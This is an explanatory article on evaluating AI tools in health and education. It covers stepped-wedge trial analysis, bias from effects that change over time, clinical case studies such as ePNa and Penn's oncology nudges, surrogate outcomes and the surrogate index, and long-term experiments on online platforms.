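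The drawback is that later periods contain more users. In the table, the ten cells with the system fall in period 4 on average, and the ten cells without it fall in period 2. Suppose the death rate is falling by 0.2 percentage points per period for unrelated reasons. A simple comparison of patients with and without the system would then show a reduction of 0.4 points even if the system had no effect. Randomising the order doesn't prevent this, because every order puts more users in the later periods. The analysis has to model the trend over time, and the estimated effect depends on getting that model right.

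### The standard model

Most analyses descend from a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + θXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

- Yᵢⱼₖ is the outcome of person *k* in group *i* during period *j*.
- μ is the average outcome in the first period, under usual care.
- βⱼ is how much period *j* differs from the first period for everyone, for instance because of a bad flu season.
- Xᵢⱼ is 1 if group *i* has the system in period *j*, and 0 if it does not.
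- θ is the effect of the system.
- αᵢ is how much group *i* differs permanently from the average group. The model treats these differences as random draws with variance τ².
- εᵢⱼₖ is the remaining variation between individuals, with variance σ².

The intracluster correlation used in the design effect is τ²/(τ² + σ²) in this notation. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, researchers usually put the same terms into a logistic model, which works with odds.

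θ has no subscript for time. The model assumes that the system has its full effect at once and keeps it for the rest of the trial. That is doubtful for most AI tools. Staff may need months to learn when to trust an alert, or they may respond eagerly at first and later start to ignore it.

### How a growing benefit can look like harm

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that, if the effect changes with exposure time, the constant-effect analysis estimates θ as a weighted sum of the effects at the different exposure times. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. The estimate can therefore have the opposite sign from the true average effect, however many patients the trial recruits.

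An example with two groups and three periods shows this. Group A starts using a system in period 2 and group B in period 3. The outcome is a health score, where higher is better. The system raises the score by 1 point in a group's first period of use and by 4 points in its second. For simplicity, the groups are otherwise identical, nothing else changes over time, and there is no random variation.

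| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| **Group B** | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| **A minus B** | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With a separate fixed term for each group and each period, the least-squares estimate of θ depends only on the bottom row:

estimate = (gap in period 2) − ½ × (gap in period 1 + gap in period 3)

This formula makes sense if the effect is constant. In period 1 neither group has the system and in period 3 both have it, so any gap in those periods must be a permanent difference between the groups. In period 2 only group A has the system, so the gap is the permanent difference plus the effect. Subtracting the permanent difference from the period 2 gap leaves the effect.

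Here the result is 1 − ½ × (0 + 3) = −0.5, which indicates harm even though the system helped everyone who used it. The gap of 3 points in period 3 arose because group A had used the system for longer, but the model has no term for length of use. It treats the gap as a sign that group A was better all along, so A's lead of 1 point in period 2 is smaller than the model would predict if the system had no effect.

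Write δ₁ for the effect in a group's first period of use and δ₂ for the effect in its second. The gap in period 2 is δ₁ and the gap in period 3 is δ₂ − δ₁, so

estimate = δ₁ − ½(δ₂ − δ₁) = 1.5δ₁ − 0.5δ₂

The estimate is negative whenever a benefit more than triples between the first period and the second. If the model treats the group differences as random, as Hussey and Hughes did, the weight on the later effect is between −0.5 and 0. *Be careful what you ask for*, by Hughes, Kenny and colleagues, gives examples of negative weights in larger designs, with six exposure periods in which the first has a weight above 1 and the last a weight below 0.

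The error can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a tool helps by 1 point at first but does 2 points of harm in the second period, because staff have stopped checking for themselves. The estimated benefit is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 points, which is more than the tool ever produced.

So the standard analysis is least reliable for effects that build up slowly. A delay in a system's benefits could make the system appear harmful in the trial's results.

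### A separate effect for each period of exposure

Replacing θ with a separate effect for each exposure time (δ₁, δ₂ and so on) fixes this. In the example, δ₁ is the gap in period 2 minus the gap in period 1, which is 1. The gap in period 3 minus the gap in period 1 is δ₂ − δ₁, which is 3, so δ₂ is 4. The average of the two effects is 2.5, which is correct.

The extra flexibility makes the estimate less precise. If chance affects each of the six averages in the table equally and independently, the estimate of the average effect has 7/3 times the variance of the constant-effect estimate, so the trial would need about 2.3 times as many patients to be equally precise. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, found that realistic designs generally needed about 2.5 to 3 times as many patients per group in each period to keep a 90% chance of detecting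 the same effect.

Late effects are much harder to estimate precisely. In the four-group table, all four groups supply data on the first period of use, but only group A supplies any on the fourth. For a six-step design, Kenny and colleagues calculated that a trial would need about 100 patients per group in each period to estimate the effect in the first period of use, and nearly 800 for the sixth. Adding periods at the end of the trial helped surprisingly little, but adding them at the start, before anyone had the system, helped a good deal.

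As a compromise, researchers can estimate separate effects for the first few periods and assume a constant effect afterwards. This is sensible if they have a good reason to expect the effect to level off by then and they choose the cut-off before seeing the data.

Kenny's team recommend allowing for effects that change over time in every stepped-wedge trial unless there is compelling evidence that the effect is immediate and sustained, according to Statistics Views' *Lay abstract for Statistics in Medicine article*. They add that some past trials may be worth reanalysing. The main objection is that few health systems can make a trial two or three times larger. But a smaller trial that may get the direction of the effect wrong is also a poor use of resources, and a constant effect is hard to defend as the default assumption for software that people have to learn to use.

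### When the effect depends on the date

In period 3 of the example, both groups have the system, so the remedy's calculation of δ₂ works only if group B's first period of use has the same effect as group A's did one period earlier. This assumption fails if the developer released a better version in between.

Lee and colleagues study effects that vary with calendar time in this way. A treatment for heat stroke may work better in summer, for example, or usual care may improve until a new tool adds little. Neither change depends on how long a hospital has had the treatment or tool. The paper distinguishes these varying effects from ordinary calendar trends, which change outcomes whether or not people have the system and which βⱼ already accounts for.

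They find that the old constant-effect estimate holds up fairly well when the effect varies only with the date. But a model that lets the effect vary with exposure time can give an estimate with the wrong sign if the effect actually varies with the date, and vice versa. In the two-group example, a model with a separate effect for each calendar period gives −0.5, the same false finding of harm as before.

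In the last period, both groups have the system, so no analysis can separate its effect from that of the period itself without further assumptions. Suppose that everyone gets the same benefit in period 3, however long they have used the system. Both groups' scores rise equally and the gap between them is zero. The data look exactly as they would if the system did nothing and period 3 was a good month. Lee and colleagues leave the final period out of their calendar-time average for this reason.

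Their analysis also leaves out effects that vary with both calendar time and time since adoption, which may well be the usual situation for AI. Staff start learning when their own hospital adopts the software, and updates tend to reach every hospital at the same time. Freezing the software for the length of the trial removes one source of calendar variation, but the version tested may be out of date by the end.

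### Pneumonia software in 16 hospitals

Intermountain Healthcare, a non-profit health system based in Utah, introduced ePNa in the emergency departments of 16 community hospitals. The tool uses a patient's electronic record to estimate how severe their pneumonia is, and recommends tests, antibiotics and whether to admit them. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (Hueda-Zavaleta, Flores-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a hybrid of algorithmic risk scoring and conventional guideline rules.

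In *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) divided the hospitals into six clusters, which switched at two-month intervals between December 2017 and November 2018. Of 6,848 patients, 4,536 were treated before the switch and 2,312 after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds of death were 38% lower (odds ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79).

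However, the order was not random. An earlier study had found fewer deaths with ePNa, and Intermountain had promised priority to the hospitals that had served as its comparison group. The rollout was staggered like a stepped wedge, but it lacked the protection of a random order, which Dean and colleagues list as a limitation.

The patients were also younger and less severely ill after the switch. Their median age fell from 68 to 63, and their average risk of death, estimated with a severity score, fell from 7% to 4%. Dean and colleagues separately predicted each patient's risk from measured characteristics alone. Predicted deaths fell by 1.4 percentage points, while actual deaths fell by 3.8. So healthier patients account for over a third of the raw improvement, and the other 2.4 points could reflect ePNa, unmeasured differences between the patients, or a general decline in deaths.

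A general decline in pneumonia deaths is hard to rule out. Dean and colleagues say that they allowed for trends by including the scheduled date of implementation, but their published model has a term for season and none for calendar period. If deaths were falling steadily over the three years of data, the model's estimate of ePNa's effect would include part of that fall. Their best evidence against this comes from shorter comparisons, in which a slow trend should produce a weaker apparent effect. But the odds ratio was 0.66 using only the 12 months on either side of the switch, and 0.64 (0.44 to 0.93) using only six.

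The size of the effect is still puzzling. Antibiotic choices that agreed with ePNa's recommendations rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and patients got their first dose about eight and a half minutes sooner. Clinicians used the tool for 67% of eligible patients. If only those patients benefited, a 38% reduction overall would require a reduction of about 57% among them, a lot to expect from such modest changes in care. Dean and colleagues suggest that some patients may have done better because they avoided the hazards of a hospital stay, since the share treated at home rose from 29% to 47%. But deaths among patients sent home did not fall (1.4% before and 2.0% after, a difference that could be chance). The largest reduction was among patients admitted directly to intensive care.

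Hueda-Zavaleta and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on mortality as low across the three deployed systems in their review, including ePNa. That rating seems right. A benefit is quite plausible, but the reduction in deaths is probably smaller than a third.

### Prompting doctors to talk about dying

Many people with cancer die without having a recorded conversation with their doctor about what matters to them and which treatments they want. The University of Pennsylvania Health System used machine learning to predict which patients were likely to die within 180 days. Each week it sent clinicians a list of up to six high-risk patients with upcoming appointments, along with an email showing how many of these conversations they had held compared with their colleagues. It also texted clinicians a reminder on the morning of each appointment.

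Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, randomised the order of a rollout across nine clinics, arranged into eight groups. All the groups gave usual care for four weeks, and then every four weeks two more groups switched to the prompts. The share of visits leading to a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2% for high-risk patients and from 1.3% to 4.6% for all patients.

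Staggered starts can make the patients seen with prompts look very different from those seen without them, even when the order is random. The gastrointestinal cancer clinic accounted for 5% of the visits without prompts and 20% of the visits with them, while the myeloma clinic accounted for 21% and 5%. The model therefore needs a term for each group.

The analysis used fixed terms for groups and periods and assumed a single constant effect, as in the example with two groups. If the prompts became more effective as clinicians got used to them, the estimate was probably too low. The constant-effect assumption therefore makes the size of the increase less certain, but it gives no reason to doubt that conversations increased. In a later analysis covering 40 weeks, the raw rates for high-risk patients were 3.4% and 13.5%, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. The adjusted odds ratio was lower, at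 2.62, possibly because conversations were becoming more common anyway or because the constant-effect model underestimated a growing effect.

A recorded conversation is a process measure. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the 40-week analysis, also examined the care of 1,188 patients who died. The share who had chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days was 10.4% without the prompts and 7.5% with them. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57). Deaths in hospital, use of intensive care and hospice enrolment did not clearly differ.

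The adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 is somewhat suspect. The raw figures give 0.70, and a difference that small could easily be chance. If 0.25 is right, about a quarter of the patients in the prompted group would have had late treatment without the prompts, more than twice the rate under usual care. That could happen if the clinics with the highest rates switched early. But the adjustment for eight clinic groups and every period relies on only 24 patients who had late treatment under usual care.

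*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) reports that spending in the last six months of life was about $75 a day lower with the prompts (confidence interval $14 to $136), or $13,747 per patient. Cancer drugs accounted for more than half of the difference. This fits the finding of less chemotherapy near death, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same trial and largely the same patients. The lower spending also can't show that the patients were better off. Less treatment is an improvement if the patients didn't want more, and Manz and colleagues did not measure quality of life or distress.

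*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* describes another trial of prompts, with 4,450 high-risk patients and a concurrent comparison group. Prompting both clinicians and patients led to only a marginal increase in recorded conversations, but the comparison group received an active programme rather than usual care.

### Two trials awaiting results

The VITAL-MD trial tests DeepCARS, software that uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest on general wards. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. Four South Korean hospitals switched to the software in random order over the 12 months to March 2026, and results should follow in 2027. The planners expected about 72,700 patients, of whom 7,002 would cross the software's alert threshold.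 They designed the trial to detect a fall in the cardiac arrest rate from 6.7% to 4.0% among those high-risk patients.

All those patients come from just four hospitals, which can switch in only 24 orders. A test that relied purely on the random order could therefore never give a p value below 1/24, or about 0.04. The planned analysis instead gets its precision from a statistical model and corrects for the small number of hospitals. The main model has terms for time and a single term for the software's effect. It leaves out patients who were in hospital during the week of the switch, but a week is too short for staff to learn a new system. If the effect grew or faded over the year, the estimate could be misleading for the reasons Kenny and colleagues gave.

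Focusing on high-risk patients could also bias the result. DeepCARS updates its score whenever staff record new vital signs. If staff check patients more often once they have the software, more people at fairly low risk will cross the high-risk threshold at some point. The rate of cardiac arrest among "high-risk" patients would then fall even if the software prevented no arrests. Kim and colleagues also plan to analyse all ward patients, which avoids this problem.

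LuAna, a trial in Brazil, accounts for time more carefully. General practitioners and other non-specialists in nine cities read chest X-rays, at first alone and later with help from AI. The cities switch in random order within three batches, according to da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues in *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*. The statistical model includes both calendar time and time since rollout, so it partly allows for doctors learning as they go. The developers have frozen the software for the length of the trial.

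Doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's output, even after the switch, which should help show whether their unaided reading improves or worsens with experience of the tool. Data collection was due to finish in September 2026, with results expected by January 2027. The main outcome is whether doctors spot abnormalities that specialist radiologists also see. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't directly measure illness or deaths.

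### Outcomes that arrive after everyone has switched

Once the last group switches to the system, no unexposed group remains. The longest exposure that a stepped-wedge trial can compare directly with usual care is therefore the gap between the first switch and the last. This gap was 12 weeks in the Pennsylvania trial and is about seven months in VITAL-MD. Data collected after the last switch come only from people who have the system, so they don't show what would have happened to those people without it.

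The Pennsylvania team followed patients for 40 weeks, and every clinic had the prompts from week 17. A change in end-of-life care during the last 24 weeks could have come from the prompts or from anything else that changed in those months. The spending analysis counted deaths up to December 2020, more than a year after the last clinics switched. That period includes most of the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted cancer care and probably affected far more patients in the prompted group than in the comparison group.

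The limit is less severe if people encounter the system only once. Researchers could follow patients treated for pneumonia a month before ePNa arrived, and patients treated a month after, for as long as they liked, because later changes at the hospital don't alter the care each group received at the time. The comparison weakens as the earlier patients come back and get the new care, and it fails altogether for people who visit every few weeks, as many cancer patients do.

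A stepped-wedge trial also fails when the delayed effect is on the staff. For example, doctors who use AI may gradually lose the ability to read X-rays unaided. Measuring the effect of two years of AI use by direct comparison requires some doctors who have gone two years without it, so the last group would have to wait more than two years for its turn. Few organisations would accept that, and the software the first group started with would probably be obsolete by then.

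## Using early measures to stand in for later outcomes

A school or hospital that can't wait years for a final outcome can use an early measure, called a surrogate, to predict it, but not every early measure is suitable.

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot and wants to know how it will affect what they still know in three years. The number of exercises they complete is a process measure. Having a desk at home is a correlate. Pupils with desks may well know more, but mostly because their families differ in other ways, so handing out desks might achieve little. The score on an end-of-term test taken without the chatbot is a plausible surrogate. The exercise count is both a process measure and a surrogate if the school also uses it to predict later knowledge.

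A surrogate has to do more than predict the final outcome. It has to capture how the treatment changes that outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for this: once we know the surrogate, knowing who had the treatment tells us nothing more about the final outcome. Write W for treatment (1 with the system, 0 without), S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome. Prentice's original version used the surrogate alone, as Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, but researchers now usually add X, the characteristics people had before treatment:

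P(Y | S, X, W = 1) = P(Y | S, X, W = 0)

Suppose two pupils were alike at the start of term and got the same score at the end, but only one used the chatbot. If the condition holds, knowing which pupil used it doesn't help to predict what each will remember. The condition fails if the chatbot user crammed and will forget sooner, in which case the test score overstates the chatbot's lasting benefit.

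AI can easily change the relationship between an early measure and the later outcome. In the Kenyan trial, where officers could copy from AI Consult, a good record written with the AI is probably weaker evidence of good care than an equally good record written without it.

### How a better early measure can accompany a worse outcome

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed a promising way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by first giving patients the drugs, then randomising the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so every participant had already responded well on the surrogate measure.

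*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking them died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk ratio was 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths from arrhythmia were more common with the drugs, so they apparently suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate, but caused dangerous rhythms in another way.

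Disputes of this kind continue. Liu and colleagues mention aducanumab, which received accelerated approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain, although two large trials had conflicting results on how patients fared.

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate normally means a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In this invented example, half the pupils are confident and half are struggling, and the chatbot affects exam scores only by changing how many exercises pupils do.

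| | Change in weekly exercises | Exam points gained per extra exercise | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident pupils** | +4 | 0.5 | +2 |
| **Struggling pupils** | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| **All pupils** | +1 | 1.75 | −2 |

The average score falls by 2 points, even though practice helps every pupil and the chatbot increases the average amount of practice. The extra practice goes to pupils who gain little from it. Multiplying the two averages in the bottom row would wrongly predict a gain of 1.75 points.

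A school that knew which pupils were struggling could analyse the two groups separately and get the right answer, which is why X belongs in Prentice's condition. But often nobody has measured the characteristic that matters. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more now and are more likely to keep subscribing. Some of the link between viewing and subscribing is due to free time, so a company that predicts renewals from viewing will overestimate how much an increase in viewing raises renewals.

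### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the final outcome. The method needs two datasets. One is a new trial, which records who had the treatment and how they did early on, but not yet the final outcome. The other consists of past records that contain both early and final outcomes, and need not show who had the treatment. There are three steps:

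1. In the past records, estimate the average final outcome for people with each combination of early measures and prior characteristics. This is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. In the new trial, use each person's early measures and characteristics to compute their predicted final outcome, μ(Sᵢ, Xᵢ).
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

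If the index is a linear formula, the estimate is calculated by multiplying the effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding the results. Suppose that in past records each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If a chatbot raises maths scores by 5 points and lowers reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is 5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8 percentage points. Because the weights come from past records, the school can combine the two conflicting results without deciding for itself how much reading matters.

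Using several measures also reduces the risk of being misled by a treatment that improves only one of them. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advert. In past data, people who click on adverts often go on to buy, but a clickbait advert attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. An index based on clicks alone would therefore predict sales that never happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Similarly, using several different tests makes it harder to mistake the results of teaching to the test for learning.

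### What the index assumes

The first premise is that the groups in the new trial are comparable, which random assignment ensures. AI deployments often lack random assignment. Intermountain's pneumonia software reached hospitals in an order that wasn't random, and people choose for themselves whether to use many consumer products. If keen pupils choose the chatbot, their test scores would have been better even without it, and the index will wrongly count that difference as a predicted long-term benefit.

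The second premise is Prentice's condition, which has two parts. The early measures must capture every route by which the treatment affects the final outcome, and nothing unmeasured may influence both the early measures and the final outcome. The first part is hard to meet for general-purpose AI because it can affect the outcome by so many routes. A language model that comments on any part of a consultation could change diagnoses, prescriptions, the length of the visit and what the clinician learns, and few trials measure all of these.

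Early measures are also harder to use when a deployment is permanent. A job-training course ends, and researchers can then study how its effects carry over, but a hospital that installs software usually keeps it, so the software goes on affecting patients after the early measurements. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard index estimates the effect of using a system for the length of the trial and then removing it. An organisation deciding whether to keep the system needs to know the effect of using it throughout.

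Their alternative uses each period's measures to predict the next period's while the treatment continues. They tested it on two experiments at WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, each with more than a million users. On average, its bias was 59.8% lower than that of two simpler forecasting methods.

Bibaut and colleagues deal with unmeasured influences by using many past randomised experiments. A company that has run them can look at how the changes they caused in early measures relate to the changes they caused in later outcomes. Because chance decided who was in each experimental group, an unmeasured influence such as free time can't explain the relationship. Streaming services have run enough experiments to do this, but a hospital with one or two past trials hasn't.

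The third premise is that early and final outcomes are related in the same way in both datasets. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of researchers using Mexican social security records to predict the long-term effects of a training programme in Guatemala. The same employment history might lead to different careers in the two countries, which would violate the premise.

For AI, the records used to link early measures to later outcomes often come from a different period than the deployment, rather than a different place. Records with ten years of later outcomes necessarily describe people who were at school or in hospital ten years ago, before language models. A well-written essay, which predicted a good deal about a pupil then, predicts less if pupils can get a chatbot to write it.

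The relationship can also stop holding because somebody is trying to improve the surrogate. A participant in a workshop of platform experts described a company finding that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The company could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without giving anyone a reason to stay. The risk is probably greater when software does the optimising, since a system that ranks posts by predicted clicks will promote whatever gets clicks, whether or not people are glad they clicked.

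Worse, researchers can't detect these failures from the standard data. The trial lacks the final outcome and the past records lack the treatment, so no combination of results could contradict the three premises taken together. Checking them requires an older trial that followed people long enough to measure the final outcome.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues used a trial from the 1980s in which California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job assistance programme called GAIN, and researchers followed them for nine years. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not. The programme raised participants' employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years (standard error 1.2). The effect was large at first and then declined.

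To test the index, the team hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. The past records came from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, and the team ignored which of them had been in the programme. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter. The table compares the index with the "naive" method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

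| Quarters of data | Index | Naive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 18 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| **Actual nine-year effect** | **6.4** | **6.4** |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the naive estimate was nearly double that result. The index was equally accurate for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

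The comparison makes the index look slightly more accurate than it was, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters of data used to calculate the index. But those quarters are only a sixth of the period. The figures imply a predicted effect of about 5.0 points over the remaining 30 quarters, and the actual effect was 5.3, so the forecast was good.

Stopping at six quarters is easier to justify once the answer is known. After four quarters, the index gave 4.7 points with a standard error of 0.5, or a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7 to 5.7, which excludes the 6.4 points that the trial eventually measured. The interval does not account for the possibility that four quarters are too few to satisfy Prentice's condition. Platform experts report the same problem in their own work, especially when the early measures explain little of the final outcome. The predictions then vary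 little from person to person, which makes the interval narrow even though the surrogate is poor.

With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the premises. Prentice's condition failed with three or fewer quarters of data but seemed to hold with six. The third premise failed because people in Riverside later had employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record (t-statistic −3.0). The index may still have worked because a shortfall that is equal in both arms cancels out when one arm's result is subtracted from the other's.

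The team also calculated the possible range of the effect on employment under fewer assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the effect could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without the third premise, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The precision of the 6.1 estimate therefore comes more from the premises than from the data.

A later study of the same trial, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), also found that adding more quarters and more kinds of measure brought the index closer to the true effect. But an index that works for GAIN may not work elsewhere, even for job training. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) report that the standard index gave biased results for Job Corps, another training programme. They blame unmeasured traits such as ability and motivation. Their version uses indirect measures of these traits, and its results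 closely matched those of the original experiment.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials. This seems like the right goal for AI too, but someone first has to run the long trials needed to check the indices.

### How often short tests give the right answer

Online platforms have the most practice at checking short-term results against longer ones. Many run more than 10,000 randomised experiments a year, and most of these experiments last no more than a few weeks.

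*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix, which together compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. An index built from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no significant difference) as the results measured over 63 days about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that always answered "no difference" would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The reported shares are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant difference in about 86.5% of cases, 7.5 points more than the 63-day data, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

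The results for launches are more useful. Of the changes that the index supported launching, the 63-day data also supported 79% (the index's *precision*). Of the changes that the 63-day data supported launching, the index also supported 65% (its *recall*). So using the index would mean launching 65 of every 100 changes that the 63-day data supported, plus about 17 that it didn't. None of those extra changes was significantly harmful at 63 days.

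This is probably a good trade for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed launches, whereas cutting tests from two months to two weeks could quadruple the number it can run. A health system that tests one tool every few years can't make up for a missed benefit by running more experiments. The 63-day period is also still short, and the 14 early days used to predict its outcome are 22% of it.

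Other companies' results are mixed. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used six months of revenue and reading habits to decide which subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get discounts. The resulting policy did about as well as one based on actual long-term revenue, although the comparison had limited power to detect a difference. At the music service Pandora, researchers compared predictions from non-experimental data with the results of a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts. The predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

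Both cases appear in *Evaluating for the Long Term* by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), the broadest account of industry experience. It draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft, for example, couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself.

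Effects change in size over time, especially effects on whether people keep coming back. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users may take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it grows along an exponential curve, a seven-day test would capture only about 15% of the eventual effect.

The claim that reversals are rare is harder to assess. The experts think published cases make reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals make interesting stories. But companies usually end an experiment early if the first results look bad, so they seldom learn whether an apparent failure would have become a success. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

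The known reversals are also concentrated in certain kinds of change. The experts singled out changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive monetisation in games (which raises revenue until players leave), and some pricing experiments, where the timing of advance bookings can distort early results. An organisation testing one of these changes should be much less willing to rely on a short test.

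### Two reversals at Facebook

Facebook ran an experiment in which some users received only the few notifications most relevant to them. At first, these users spent less time on Facebook than users who got the normal number. A company looking only at the first weeks would have concluded that fewer notifications were bad for business.

The data scientists suspected that people who were more satisfied would eventually use the service more, so they kept the experiment running. Usage slowly went back up over the following months, according to their account in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). After a year, the people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others. The team's explanation is that people's habits took a long time to change, and that with fewer interruptions they came to open the app more often on their own.

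The second reversal came from a *holdback group*, a randomly chosen group that still goes without a change after everyone else has received it. Facebook's ranking formula included terms that pushed down low-quality posts, and the company left some of these terms out for a random group of users. Switching off the terms aimed at clickbait and at pages that exist mainly to show adverts had the biggest impact.

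After one month, the users with the less protected feed were more active by most measures. For instance, they saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Facebook's protections therefore seemed to hurt the business after one month but help it after two years.

An index built from a month of activity would very likely have been wrong in the same way. Ordinary users who are more active this month are more likely to still be around in two years, so the index would have counted the extra activity as a good sign. But activity that comes from clickbait isn't followed by the same long-term use as activity that comes from interest.

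Similar delays occurred at YouTube and Bing. When YouTube pushed down videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, so a count of searches would have made the worse search engine look more popular. They then gradually came back less often.

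Long holdback experiments are the most direct way to discover such effects, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace them. But engineers have to maintain an old version, and some users go without a better one. Companies also tend to keep updating the version they are testing, which makes it less clear what the final result measures. Even so, a few long experiments are enough to check whether a surrogate has correctly predicted the direction of long-term effects. Learning a whole index from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many.

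### From retention to wellbeing, learning and health

All these platform results concern business outcomes, such as revenue, viewing and retention (whether people keep using the service). Retention would be a convenient measure if it also showed whether the service was good for users, since companies already track it for every user.

There is a reasonable case that retention tracks people's interests, at least roughly. People can tell when a product wastes their time, and they eventually leave. In the Facebook, YouTube and Bing examples, the early figures favoured what most people would call the worse service, but the later figures favoured the better one. Facebook's team reported that fewer notifications increased satisfaction as well as use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also found that platforms can increase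 retention by ranking partly on quality and on surveys of what users want to see, rather than only on predicted clicks and similar behaviour. This would be surprising if retention had nothing to do with people's interests.

But this argument works only for effects that users notice and care about enough to leave. A pupil can enjoy a chatbot for years without realising how little they are learning. Someone using a health app has no way to tell that its advice is slightly worse than a nurse would have given. A surrogate would be most useful for measuring diffuse harms, but retention is weakest there because people are least likely to notice those harms.

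Retention can also fall *because* a service helped. Children stop needing a good reading tutor once they read well, and people stop using a good insomnia programme once they sleep well. A company that maximised retention for products like these would favour versions that helped users less.

The finding that effects rarely change sign doesn't transfer easily either, because it mostly describes cases where an early measure predicts a later version of itself, such as two weeks of viewing predicting two months of viewing. For ten-year survival, the equivalent would be two-week survival, which isn't worth measuring in people who are mostly healthy. The workshop's own experts expected simple surrogates to do badly when the final outcome is a rare, one-off event, or when a product is new or radically changed. The first condition covers deaths and graduations, and the second covers many AI deployments.

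Learning may be especially prone to reversals, because practice that feels slow and difficult can make knowledge last. A chatbot that removes the difficulty could improve this week's homework and next month's retention but leave pupils doing worse in the exam.

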